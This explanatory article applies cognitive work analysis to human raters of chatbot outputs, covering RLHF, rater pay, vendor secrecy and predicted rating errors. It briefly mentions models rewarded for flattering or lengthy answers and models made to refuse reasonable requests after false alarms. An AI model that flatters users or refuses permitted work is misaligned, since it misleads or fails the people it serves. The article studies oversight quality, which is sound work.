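# Cognitive work analysis of the people who review and rate AI model outputs

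## Who rates model outputs, and how do their ratings reach the model?

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people to judge what the chatbots write. Raters compare, score or criticise model outputs. Reviewers check other raters' work, and red-teamers try to make a model produce harmful or forbidden output so that the company can fix the fault. Companies use these judgements to train their models and to decide whether a new version is better than the old one and safe to release.

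Cognitive work analysis is a method from human factors research, the study of how people work with tools and procedures. Analysts use it to describe a job by its constraints, the features that limit what a worker can know, do or decide. A rater's constraints include timers, missing sources and forced choices. Any of these can lead to an oversight error, which is a judgement that approves a faulty output, rejects a sound one, or records a preference nobody holds. The harm from such an error depends on where the rating goes next.

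### From a comparison to a trained model

Most ratings used in training reach the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers turned to RLHF because nobody can specify what makes an answer good in a form that a computer could optimise. However, Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people can tell a good answer from a bad one more easily than they can write a good one.

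The process starts with a language model that has already learnt from examples to follow instructions. Developers give it a prompt and sample two or more answers, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. In a task called a preference comparison, a rater reads the answers and marks the better one. The scale often has five points, running from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no tie, but the developers reduced each rating to A or B before training, which discarded how strongly the rater felt and whether the rater hesitated. If both answers are wrong, the rating records only which one is less bad.

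Next the developers fit a reward model, a model trained on ratings to predict which output a rater would prefer. It is usually a language model with its final stage altered so that it gives out a single number, the reward, for each answer. To connect rewards with choices, most developers use the Bradley-Terry formula. If answer A has reward *a* and answer B has reward *b*, then:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*)))

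The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so about 73 raters in 100 should choose A. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same result, since only the difference counts. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to maximize the probability it assigns to the raters' actual choices across all the comparisons.

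The formula has no term for the rater, and the data do not show whether a rater found two answers hard to separate or clicked without reading. If four in ten raters in the example chose at random, the share preferring A would drop from 73 to 64 per cent, and the fitted difference in reward would shrink from 1 to about 0.57, although the answers had not changed. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) calls the formula common and successful in this field, but adds that it was unclear why a method devised for ranking players in games should work on text, where raters compare only a small fraction of the possible pairs.

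In the last step, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Raters do not see these answers. The reward model scores them by generalising from the raters' earlier choices, including the mistaken ones.

Developers usually repeat this loop several times, because comparisons work best when the answers come from the current model or a closely related one. Meta collected data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages. The ratings often come from outside vendors. Lambert describes a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, in which batches arrive weekly over six weeks and the buyer expects to discard more of the early ones for poor quality. Some errors therefore never reach a model, but the buyer can discard only what it recognises as bad.

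### The workers and who pays them

Nobody publishes a count of the people who do this work. The available figures come from job adverts, vendors' publicity and journalists, and they measure different things.

Crowdworkers do small tasks on online platforms and are paid per task. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan living in Medellín, works for five platforms and makes between 5 and 25 US cents a task, according to *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP report published by Dawn. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who interviewed such workers from 30 countries, told AFP that most are between 18 and 30 and live in low-wage countries. AFP also reported that Remotasks, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, pays around one cent for tasks that can take hours. Scale says that its hourly rates match or exceed the local minimum wage. Many crowdworkers label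 images rather than rate a chatbot's answers, so these figures describe crowdwork in general.

Contract raters have something closer to an ordinary job, at a vendor that serves one large client. Fraizer (2025) reported in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* that GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, employed about 1,400 raters for Google in May 2025, down from 1,800 that January. Generalists started at $16 an hour. "Super raters", who usually hold a master's degree or a doctorate, got $20 or more for the same kind of task, and people hired through staffing agencies earned about two-thirds as much as their colleagues. A union organiser estimated that Google had up to 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors. Google says that GlobalLogic's raters are Hitachi's employees and that Hitachi is responsible for their conditions.

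The newest group of raters is paid professionals, including lawyers, doctors, bankers, programmers and journalists. They freelance through brokers such as Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1, which Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes as middlemen for companies like OpenAI and Meta. A Mercor spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, four-fifths of them in the United States. Mercor also claims more than five million experts in its network, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*, but that figure includes everyone who ever signed up.

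Their advertised pay is high and varies widely. *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board AITraining.jobs compiles from the platforms' own listings, put the median for roles open to US residents at $90 an hour on 4 December 2026, both for red-teaming and for mathematics and science. In law, medicine and finance, platform medians ranged from $24 at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge. In October, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

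An advertised rate is a poor guide to income, because the work comes and goes. Mercor pays out more than $1.5 million a day, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, published in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), gives Mercor's own figure of about 30,000 people working on its platform each week. Dividing the payout by the number of workers gives between $250 and $350 a week per person. This is a rough estimate because the figures come from different months, but at $90 an hour it would amount to three or four hours' work.

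Reviewers and red-teamers come from the same pools. OpenAI's projects can include more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document Cox obtained for *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026). Some contractors check others' work, partly to catch those who let a chatbot do the rating. Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, so there was at least one other company between these raters and OpenAI. As for red-teaming, workers suing Scale AI in the United States say they had to talk with a chatbot about questions such as how to poison a person. Scale told AFP that it warns workers about such topics beforehand and lets them stop.

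### Training, measuring, testing

A rating can serve three purposes, and the same mistake does different damage in each. In training, an error becomes part of the reward model and affects answers on other subjects. Scattered errors mostly add noise, as the random clicks did in the example above. An error that many raters share is worse, because the reward model learns it as a preference.

Companies also use ratings to measure a product, typically by asking which of two versions gives better answers. Rating errors here don't change either version, but they mislead the people choosing between them. If raters prefer longer answers, a bias that Lambert lists among the known problems of preference data, the wordier version wins whether or not it is more helpful. A larger sample doesn't remove this bias and makes the company more confident in the wrong result.

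Averages matter much less in safety testing. If a red-teamer marks a dangerous answer as harmless, the company may not learn of a fault that millions of users can then find, and correct verdicts on other answers don't offset that mistake. False alarms also do harm if developers respond by making the model refuse reasonable requests.

Raters often cannot tell which of these purposes they are serving. One worker whom Dzieza interviewed graded conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of them apparently in Malaysia and Vietnam and practising their English. Managers referred to the company behind the chatbot only as "the client". Raters who do not know the purpose of their work cannot decide to take more care over a safety test than over a product survey.

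### From comparisons to rubrics and AI judges

In 2022 a typical rater chatted with a model and chose between two replies. According to Dzieza, such ratings produced chatbots that sounded clever but were still too unreliable for much real work. Programming was the exception, since a computer can test whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertising text, and AI companies have spent billions of dollars paying professionals to write tests for this kind of work.

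The result is the rubric, a list of specific criteria that a person or an AI system uses to grade an output. Lambert dates the spread of rubrics in training to late 2024 and 2025, and prints a ten-item example for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. The first criterion is whether the answer contains exactly five artefacts. Mercor's contractors now grade financial memos and legal briefs this way, and other workers write or check the rubrics. Grading against a rubric breaks one large judgement into small ones, which should make careless answers easier to spot. It also moves much of the judgement to whoever wrote the criteria, so a bad criterion affects every answer graded with it.

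AI systems have taken over part of the rating. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how large a part, and Lambert calls the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models "unknown". Developers have a financial incentive to use AI, since as of 2026 a human comparison costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while one from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. How much they have taken over depends on the task. AI models now write most of the example answers that developers use to teach instruction-following. AI judges do much of the scoring when developers evaluate models, although people still create the tests and the reference answers. Academic studies find that AI-made preference comparisons perform about as well as human ones, but the leading laboratories still buy human data and treat it as a competitive advantage. NVIDIA, which documents its methods more fully than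 most developers, combines the two.

Some researchers have had good results from sending the difficult items to people and the rest to an AI judge. If laboratories do the same, human raters are left with the cases hardest to get right.

Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between human and AI ratings is that human ratings are noisy but have little bias, while AI ratings are consistent but biased. This seems to understate human bias, since the same book describes human raters' preference for long and flattering answers.

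### What laboratories publish

Outsiders can inspect very little of this process. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. Three of the questions concern data that people make for training: its source, the workers' instructions, and the workers' pay, location and protections. These belong to a group of twelve questions about acquiring data, on which the average score was 31 per cent. Google scored 33 per cent, Anthropic 25 and OpenAI 8. OpenAI's score equals one question in twelve, so it answered at most one of the three about human work. IBM answered all twelve, which suggests that companies withhold this information by choice.

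Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. As of 2026, no developer had released an open model with both its full human preference data and an account of how that data was collected. Vendors' standard contracts often forbid buyers to release what they make with the data. The written guidelines that define good and bad outputs for raters are also rarely published. The best-known published example is still the set OpenAI released for its 2022 model InstructGPT.

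The workers could fill some of the gaps, but their contracts forbid it. Dzieza describes one Mercor agreement that allows workers to say only that they provide expertise in their field to help a leading AI laboratory improve its models.

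## What is cognitive work analysis, and what does it show about the rater's job?

Cognitive work analysis began with research on nuclear safety. In the early 1960s the engineer Jens Rasmussen worked on the reliability of reactor instruments in the electronics group at Risø, Denmark's nuclear research laboratory. Engineers at the time treated reliability as a property of equipment. *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations* (Kant, 2016) describes why Rasmussen wanted to include the operators. Designers cannot foresee every combination of rare faults, and spare equipment for all of them would cost too much, so a plant needs people who can improvise. But these people, the human element that Rasmussen and a co-author called "the imp of the system", also make mistakes that are hard to predict.

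The Risø group therefore studied people at work. *Cognitive engineering research at Risø from 1962–1979* (2001) describes a trial of a digital console in a research reactor and two field studies of professional operators. Later studies covered repair workshops, libraries, hospitals and factories. In *Taxonomy for Cognitive Work Analysis*, Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Schmidt (1990) turned the results into a general framework with seven dimensions. Kim Vicente's 1999 book *Cognitive Work Analysis* arranged the material in five phases, and later analysts have mostly kept those phases.

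### Constraints instead of procedures

The usual way to study a job is task analysis, which breaks the work into a sequence of steps. Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan (2005), in *Work Domain Analysis*, explain its weakness with the example of a house. Someone who watches how a family gets in will write down "through the front door", and may never see them forget their keys and climb through a window. A plan showing the walls, doors and windows covers both cases. Cognitive work analysis aims to provide something like that plan, describing what workers must achieve and the means available to them while leaving open the many ways they could do it.

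Rasmussen and colleagues point out that observation also misses many workable alternatives, because habit and company tradition hide them. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) adds that a record of current work is tied to current tools, so it is soon out of date when new tools change how people work. The paper calls such records descriptive and accounts of how people ought to work normative. It calls cognitive work analysis formative, because the method examines how people could do the work within its constraints.

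A company's guidelines for raters are normative, and a screen recording of a rater would be descriptive. A formative analysis can be more useful than either when a prompt is on a subject that the guidelines don't mention and the recorded rater never encountered. For example, if an answer cites a report that the rater cannot open, the rater has to trust the citation, distrust it or guess. An analyst can identify those options without watching anyone.

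Cognitive work analysis fits rating because each prompt can bring a new subject and a new way for an answer to be wrong. Rasmussen and colleagues accept that task analysis suits stable work with settled procedures, but in rating only the rating form stays the same, even if a rater fills it in hundreds of times.

### The five phases

The phases start with the work environment and end with the worker. An ambulance service can illustrate them, and the 2023 paper also uses this example.

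Work domain analysis covers the purposes, priorities, functions and physical resources of the job. An ambulance service's purpose is to get medical help to people quickly, and its resources include vehicles, crews and roads. Control task analysis identifies what has to be done in recurring situations, regardless of who does it. In an ambulance service, someone or something must rank the emergencies and assign vehicles to them. Strategies analysis identifies the different ways of doing this. For a heart attack, a dispatcher could send just the nearest crew trained in resuscitation, or could also send a closer crew with only first-aid training to help until the trained crew arrives.

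Social organisation and cooperation analysis identifies who could do each part of the work and how they could share it. A dispatcher, a driver and a piece of software can all contribute to choosing a route. The last phase, worker competencies analysis, covers what people need to be able to perceive, know and work out. The dispatcher, for instance, has to know what a first-aid crew can do for a heart attack.

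### Objections to the method

Cognitive work analysis takes a great deal of effort. Rasmussen and colleagues themselves called it "lengthy and costly", and Naikar and colleagues report that it is slow even for experts. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* discusses a very detailed analysis that the researchers had made earlier to design teams for military aircraft. They found that the final design seemed to depend more on a broad picture of the work than on the details. A coarser analysis might therefore be enough, although they concede that the detailed work may have taught them things they needed.

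The result also depends on the analyst. According to Naikar and colleagues, analysts define the levels of their models differently, and few people can apply the method unless they helped develop it or trained with an expert. Even the founding books differ on whether a model of the work domain should include activities. Naikar and colleagues responded with a nine-step procedure in which analysts draft a model, revise it twice and then validate it. The procedure makes it easier to see where two analysts disagree but still leaves much to judgement, and its authors doubt that anyone could specify the method completely.

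The hardest part of applying cognitive work analysis to raters is getting access to them. Analysts normally observe workers, interview them and ask them to walk through their tasks, but confidentiality agreements prevent outsiders from doing most of this. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Casilli describes the contracts of European content moderators, who do related work, as "really NDAs [non-disclosure agreements] disguised as work contracts". AI companies and their vendors could let analysts in. Until they do, outsiders have to rely on documents, interviews and experiments, which are enough to draft a first model but not to validate it.

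Rasmussen and colleagues also count as workers only people who accept the system's means and ends, and call the rest "intruders, saboteurs, or terrorists". A rater who secretly lets a chatbot do the rating hardly fits either description. But Rasmussen and colleagues insist that analysts allow for workers' own values and preferences, so it is sensible to treat using the chatbot as one more strategy that the constraints leave open.

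Finally, a constraint shows that an error can happen, but not how often. The best evidence for the method comes from experiments on display design, in which workers performed better with displays based on some of its concepts than with conventional ones. This supports using the method to find out what workers need to see. It doesn't establish that the method can predict error rates, which have to be measured.

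### Recent uses with AI

Researchers have started to apply the method to AI systems. *Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids* (2025) used the five phases to study how children deal with chatbots and voice assistants, including how they seek help or persist when the conversation breaks down. The 2023 paper on human-AI systems argues that a formative method suits AI because there have been few chances to watch people work with the newest tools. It also notes that nobody had yet demonstrated using the method to design teams of people and AI that reorganise themselves as circumstances change, as it proposes.

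Searches in December 2026 found no published cognitive work analysis of people who rate AI outputs, but some research comes close. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed and interviewed content moderators, data labellers and red-teamers about their work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) studied experts checking an AI system's grading, but used a different theory of work design. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) drew on Rasmussen's later work on risk for a framework of human oversight, but covers AI systems already in use.

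The analysis below is therefore new, and combines documented features of rating work with evidence from these neighbouring fields. The links between constraints and errors are inferences, and no rater has checked them.

### An abstraction hierarchy for preference rating

The main tool of work domain analysis is the abstraction hierarchy, a diagram that describes a workplace at five levels, from its purposes down to its physical objects. *Supporting Decision-Making About Patient Mobility in the Intensive Care Unit* expresses each level as a question, starting with why the unit exists. The same questions apply to a job in which raters compare two chatbot answers.

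| Level | Question | Preference rating |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Why does the job exist? | To produce judgements that a reward model can learn from |
| Priorities | How can the company tell whether the job is going well? | Accuracy, consistency, speed, cost, confidentiality |
| Functions | What has to happen to meet the priorities? | Infer the user's intent, verify claims, compare answers, apply policy, escalate unclear cases |
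| Processes | What do the objects make possible? | The prompt shows the request, the outputs show the answers, the guidelines define good and bad, the timer limits or records the minutes, the form records a choice |
| Objects | What does the rater have to work with? | Prompt, outputs, guidelines, timer (on some platforms), form |

The links going up from an entry show why it is there, and the links going down show how people can achieve it. Entries are categories, so Naikar and colleagues would list "cooking" for a home but not "boiling pasta". In the same way, "verify claims" covers both running a piece of code and looking up the dose of a medicine.

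The list of objects has some obvious gaps. The prompt may not reveal what the user wanted the response for. Raters need outside sources to verify most factual claims, and these are missing from the list unless the company supplies them or lets raters search the web. Escalation also requires its own object, such as a comment box or an "I cannot tell" button, because without one a rater who has doubts can only choose an answer anyway.

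The guidelines affect how much of the work is left to the rater. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) borrows a distinction from law and economics between standards, which are vague and need discretion, and rules, which state exactly what to do. Facebook's public Community Standards are standards in this sense, while its internal Implementation Standards are rules for how moderators should treat particular kinds of graphic image. Writing rules takes the company effort at the start but saves moderators effort on each case. In the study, clear rules and higher pay both improved annotators' performance. Rules are harder to write for a chatbot's answers, which can be about anything, so the rater often has to use their own judgement where the guidelines fall short.

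### Why the priorities compete for the same minutes

If a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with a blood thinner and the two answers disagree, the rater has to verify a claim. The reason, one level up the hierarchy, is accuracy, and above that is the need for judgements worth learning from. To verify the claim, the rater needs a source and the time to read it, which sit lower in the hierarchy. The higher-level goals of speed and low cost also affect the rater's time, because the company meets both by allowing fewer minutes for each task.

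Industry figures give a rough idea of how little time a rater can have for each comparison. At $1 a comparison, the lowest price Lambert gives, and GlobalLogic's starting wage of $16 an hour, a rater gets 3 minutes 45 seconds, even if the vendor keeps nothing. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs 3 minutes 20 seconds to read two 400-word answers once. The remaining 25 seconds have to cover the prompt, the guidelines, the form and any checking. A $10 comparison by an expert on $90 an hour allows 6 minutes 40 seconds, which is still short for a legal or medical question. These prices and wages come from different employers, so the calculations are only an illustration, but they show that a company can ask for accuracy in its guidelines while paying for little more than the time it takes to read the answers.

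Confidentiality can make checking even harder. A rater who is not allowed to show the text to anyone outside the project cannot ask a pharmacist friend about the ibuprofen.

### Why the rater may never learn the truth

Naikar and colleagues distinguish workplaces governed mainly by physical laws from those governed mainly by rules, conventions and people's intentions. A reactor is close to the physical end of this range, so if an operator misjudges a valve, the temperature changes and an instrument shows it. Rating is close to the other end. If a rater prefers the wrong advice on ibuprofen, the form sends that choice to the company and the rater sees the next task, with no sign on the screen that the advice was wrong.

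The company may send the rater a score, but the score usually comes from other people's judgements. Inter-rater agreement, or how often two raters judge the same item the same way, measures consistency, so two raters who believe the same plausible mistake agree perfectly. A reviewer's verdict depends on what they know and have time to check. Gold questions, which are tasks with known answers that companies mix in to test raters, give feedback on correctness, but only for items somebody has already solved. Programming is again an exception because raters can run the code.

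Over several months, a rater who sees only agreement scores could become good at predicting colleagues' choices without getting better at noticing false claims. The hierarchy lists accuracy and consistency together as priorities, but consistency is much easier to measure, so a company that manages by its measurements will tend to get more of it.

### The decision ladder

For control task analysis, Rasmussen and colleagues drew a diagram called the decision ladder. It shows the steps a decision could need and what the worker knows after each one. Something alerts the worker, who gathers information and identifies the situation. At the top of the ladder, the worker predicts what each option would lead to and weighs the results against the goals. Down the other side, the worker chooses a target, defines the task, plans a procedure and carries it out.

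People rarely go through every step of the ladder. An experienced operator who recognises an alarm may go straight to the right procedure, and the diagram includes shortcuts for this. Shortcuts save time and are often correct, but they fail when a familiar sign no longer indicates what it used to. For example, a rater may pick the longer answer because longer answers have usually been more thorough, even when this one isn't.

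*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* says the ladder is a template for listing what a decision requires, not a theory of how the mind works. The template doesn't specify who or what meets each requirement. This is useful for rating because companies increasingly divide the job between people and AI judges. An analyst can put both on one ladder and see which steps neither performs.

### Strategies and shared work

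Faas and colleagues provide the closest evidence on strategies. They gave psychologists and computer scientists 82 test answers graded by an AI model and 20 minutes to find its mistakes, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants had better experiences when they looked for the kinds of answers the AI was likely to grade too generously, concentrated on borderline cases, or chose tests that were easy and pleasant to grade. Choosing easy tests may be good for morale, but it leaves the difficult answers unchecked.

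Raters often have less choice than this. Unless the platform allows skipping, a rater who receives tasks one at a time cannot set aside the easy ones to save time for a hard one. The rater can only choose how to handle each comparison, by checking every claim, checking the one that matters most, comparing the answers on length and tone, or asking a chatbot. When time is short, raters abandon the thorough strategies first. This agrees with older research, cited in the 2023 paper, showing that people under time pressure tend to rely on recognising a familiar pattern instead of analysing the options.

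Companies also limit how raters can cooperate. For the safety dataset described in *AEGIS* (2024), about twelve annotators labelled prompts in a tool that hid their colleagues' work, which the developers considered essential for preventing bias. Two judgements are better evidence if neither influenced the other, but a rater who has misunderstood a policy doesn't find out from colleagues. The experts in Faas and colleagues' workshops named exchange with other overseers as one of their four main needs. A company could satisfy both aims by letting raters discuss a case after they have recorded separate judgements.

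Gaube and colleagues warn about oversight that gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. A rater who thinks both answers are dangerous but can only record a preference on the form is in roughly this position.

### Skills, rules and knowledge

For the last phase, analysts often use Rasmussen's distinction between three kinds of behaviour, which Kant summarises. Skill-based behaviour, such as scrolling and clicking, needs no conscious control. Rule-based behaviour applies a stored procedure or a rule of thumb, such as marking down an answer that gives five suggestions when the user asked for three. Knowledge-based behaviour is deliberate reasoning about something unfamiliar, such as whether an unusual proof is valid. One task can involve all three, and people move between them as they work.

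Each kind has its own typical errors. Rasmussen liked a story by the French writer Xavier de Maistre, who was daydreaming while toasting bread with tongs when a burning log fell on them. He reached for the tongs out of habit and burnt his hand. A rater who has preferred the left-hand answer ten times running can likewise click left again out of habit. Rule-based errors occur when someone applies a good rule to the wrong case, for example by penalising a five-item answer when the two extra items prevent a serious misunderstanding. In knowledge-based work, people go wrong because they lack information, expertise or time to think.

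The constraints of the job can push raters towards the wrong kind of behaviour. Checking a medical claim may require knowledge-based work, while the timer and the form suit rule-based work. If AI judges take over the easy comparisons, a time limit that was long enough for the old mix of tasks will be too short for the harder ones left to people.

Raters also differ in ways that training doesn't remove. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) asked 109 crowdworkers to label sexist and misogynistic hate speech, and the labels varied with personal characteristics such as political inclination. The same person may judge differently from one day to the next. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that sustained psychological strain could shift ratings. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, however, and it states that there is little direct evidence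 for preference ranking.

### Errors the analysis predicts

The constraints in the table apply to many rating jobs, but not all. The errors are predictions that experiments on rating or similar work can test.

| Phase | Constraint | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| Work domain | Checking and speed use the same minutes | The rater approves a false claim without checking it |
| Work domain | No feedback about truth reaches the rater | The rater repeats a mistake, and colleagues share it |
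| Control tasks | The prompt doesn't reveal why the user is asking | The rater rejects an answer that would have suited the user |
| Control tasks | The form requires a choice | The rater records a preference that nobody holds |
| Strategies | A full check takes longer than the task allows | The rater chooses by length, tone or layout |
| Social organisation and cooperation | Raters work alone and cannot question the client | Raters interpret an unclear policy in different ways |
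| Worker competencies | The task needs expertise that the rater lacks | The rater approves a mistake that an expert would notice |
| Worker competencies | The guidelines offer a rule that doesn't fit the case | The rater rejects a sound but unusual answer |

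## What does a rater do in a single task?

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media published details from the instructions for OpenAI's Project Lily, a current rating job. Hundreds of contractors on the project read real ChatGPT conversations and judge possible replies (Cox, 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'*).

### One task, from opening to submission

A rater on Project Lily starts at a dashboard and chooses a task. Choosing gives raters some control over their work but also lets them skip prompts that look difficult.

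The rater then sees a prompt that a real person typed into ChatGPT, sometimes with the whole conversation. A "user memories summary" may appear above it, outlining what the person has used the chatbot for and sometimes where they live. This context can change the right verdict, since good advice for a tenant in Texas could be wrong for one in Scotland.

The dashboard also doesn't show usernames, and OpenAI first runs each conversation through a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal details. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter sometimes removes too little and sometimes too much, especially in short texts. As a result, the rater may see something private or may lack a fact that the answer depends on, such as the date of birth in a question about pensions. The rater cannot ask the user for the missing fact.

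Next the rater writes a short summary of what the user seems to want. Anthropic's early raters needed this step less because they held the conversation themselves and then chose between two replies, in an interface that Lambert reproduces. People who write their own prompts know what they meant, but they may favour a reply that agrees with them. Whether the same person should write the prompts and rate the replies is an open question, according to Lambert. On Project Lily the rater has to guess what a stranger meant, and every later score depends on that guess. If a user wants a friendly note to a landlord about damp and the rater thinks they want a formal complaint, the rater will probably mark down the best draft.

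In the third and longest stage described in *Tus conversaciones con ChatGPT no son privadas* (Miranda, 2026), the rater reads four replies to the same prompt, marks at least three passages in each and explains what is right or wrong with them. The rater then scores each reply from 1 (unusable) to 7 (could hardly be better). Altogether, the rater writes a summary and at least twelve comments and gives four scores, whereas the simplest preference comparison takes one click.

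Developers can turn such scores into comparisons by pairing each reply with a lower-scoring one. Four replies with different scores give six pairs. Equal scores give no preference, so a rater who sees no difference between two replies doesn't have to choose one.

Some tasks shouldn't go through all these stages. OpenAI instructs raters to escalate any task with "potential safety concerns" or personal information. Raters first have to recognise such a task, which can be hard because many ordinary prompts are about someone's health, money or relationships. The reported reasons to escalate do not include doubt about whether a reply is true.

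### What the instructions ask for

One of the Lily guides defines an excellent response as one that shows an understanding of what the user wants, helps accurately, and is clear, natural and suitably warm. Many of the reported rules concern style. Raters check responses for flattery, condescension, emojis that don't suit the context, and claims to human experience such as "as a chef, I like to". Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) reports that raters flag only obvious factual mistakes, and infers that other teams check accuracy. One rater complained that the rules keep changing and often conflict.

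Raters could therefore follow the rules and still give a 7 to a fluent reply with a subtle error. This does little harm if OpenAI combines the score with a separate accuracy check. If it doesn't, the reward model is trained to treat the reply as nearly perfect.

Under OpenAI's 2022 instructions for InstructGPT, raters had to judge whether an output was helpful, truthful and harmless, and for most tasks truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness. Raters had to find out what was true, because they could prefer a less truthful output only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medical advice.

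Other current jobs fall between the two. Journalists on Scale AI's platform Outlier grade outputs for factual accuracy as well as grammar, according to Nieman Lab. In the first-person account *I Work in Hollywood*, the rater read a user's conversation with a chatbot, compared it with a "bible" of how the chatbot should behave, gave a score from 1 to 5 and wrote a justification. Five people stayed on a video call all day to answer questions from confused raters, which is more help than many raters get.

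Researchers' instructions vary just as much. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers answer ten yes-or-no questions about each output, such as whether it repeated itself, refused a reasonable request or contained a factual error. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let lawyers skip legal tasks outside their expertise and encouraged them to spend no more than 20 minutes on each evaluation. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), researchers recruited people online for studies of three to four minutes and asked them to attend to both "the content and formatting" of the responses. Under those instructions, a rater who rewards neat headings is doing what the researchers asked, and is taking a shortcut only if they judge the formatting instead of the content.

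### From first impression to verdict

The decision ladder shows where raters can take such shortcuts. The rater starts at the bottom by choosing a task and reading the screen. Writing the summary then helps the rater identify what the user needs. At the top, the rater should work out what would happen if the user followed each reply, and weigh that against the guidelines. The rater then moves down the other side by choosing a score, finding passages to mark and writing the comments.

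Here is an invented example with two answers instead of four. A user in Britain has flu and takes two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) four times a day. The user asks whether it is all right to add a hot lemon cold-and-flu drink at bedtime. Answer A is long and friendly, with headings. It says the drink is safe because it works differently from the tablets, and adds tips about rest and fluids. Answer B, in three sentences, warns that the drink probably contains paracetamol too, says the user is already at the daily limit, and suggests asking a pharmacist.

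| Step on the ladder | Rater who checks | Rater who takes a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Reads both answers and looks up the drink's ingredients | Reads the prompt and skims both answers |
| Identify the situation | The tablets already add up to 4,000 mg, the usual daily limit for adults, and the drink could add up to 1,000 mg | Skips this step |
| Predict the results | A could lead to an overdose, B to a less comfortable night | Skips this step |
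| Weigh them against the goals | Safety matters more than warmth | Skips this step |
| Choose a verdict | B is better | A looks better |
| Plan the comments | Marks the false claim in A | Looks for good points in A |
| Submit | A gets 1, B gets 6 | A gets 6, B gets 4 |

The second rater can still write three fair comments on answer A without mentioning the danger, by praising its friendly opening, clear headings and advice about fluids. Compulsory comments make it harder to submit a score without reading the answers, but they don't make the rater check what the answers say.

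A third rater might prefer B only because it mentions a pharmacist, using the rule of thumb that good medical answers send people to a professional. This rater reaches the right judgment this time and could give the same scores as the careful rater. The rule would fail if answer A had ended with the same advice.

Raters can also form a judgment before they have finished reading. Lambert describes "prefix bias", in which the beginning of an answer has too much influence on the preference. Hosking and colleagues found signs of a similar effect in a check for inattentive crowdworkers. They occasionally showed an output that the same model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rated it below the other output more than 97 per cent of the time, so nearly all were paying attention. But they also marked it as containing more factual errors and contradictions, although answering the wrong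 question doesn't make a text less accurate. The researchers suspect that people decided early that the response was bad and then expected it to have other faults.

A better interface could help with the middle of the decision ladder. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) describes a tool that six trained annotators at Google were given for judging summaries of web articles. Selecting a word highlighted it everywhere in the article and the summaries, which made it quicker to see what a summary had left out. All six called the tool useful, but one never used it and another selected 509 of the 1,836 words highlighted in the study. The researchers suspected that some had praised it to please their employer.

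Agreement between annotators was lower with the new interface (0.46) than with the old one (0.59), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The drop may not be due to highlighting, because the researchers also changed the task from picking the best of five summaries to ranking as many as the annotators wished. The annotators had also used the old interface for at least six months, and their agreement on the new one rose to 0.52 over the last 100 items.

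The new interface also recorded how often annotators changed their first choice before submitting, and the frequency of these changes was related to how well annotators agreed. A company could use such changes to find difficult comparisons, which a final score doesn't reveal. This method would miss mistakes that raters made quickly and never doubted.

### Tone, length, formatting and order

Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They instructed language models to answer some prompts assertively and others cautiously, and did not show these instructions to the crowdworkers who marked the errors. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error. The crowdworkers reported too few factual errors overall, especially when the tone was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found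 fewer. The cautious answers were more accurate partly because they were shorter and contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

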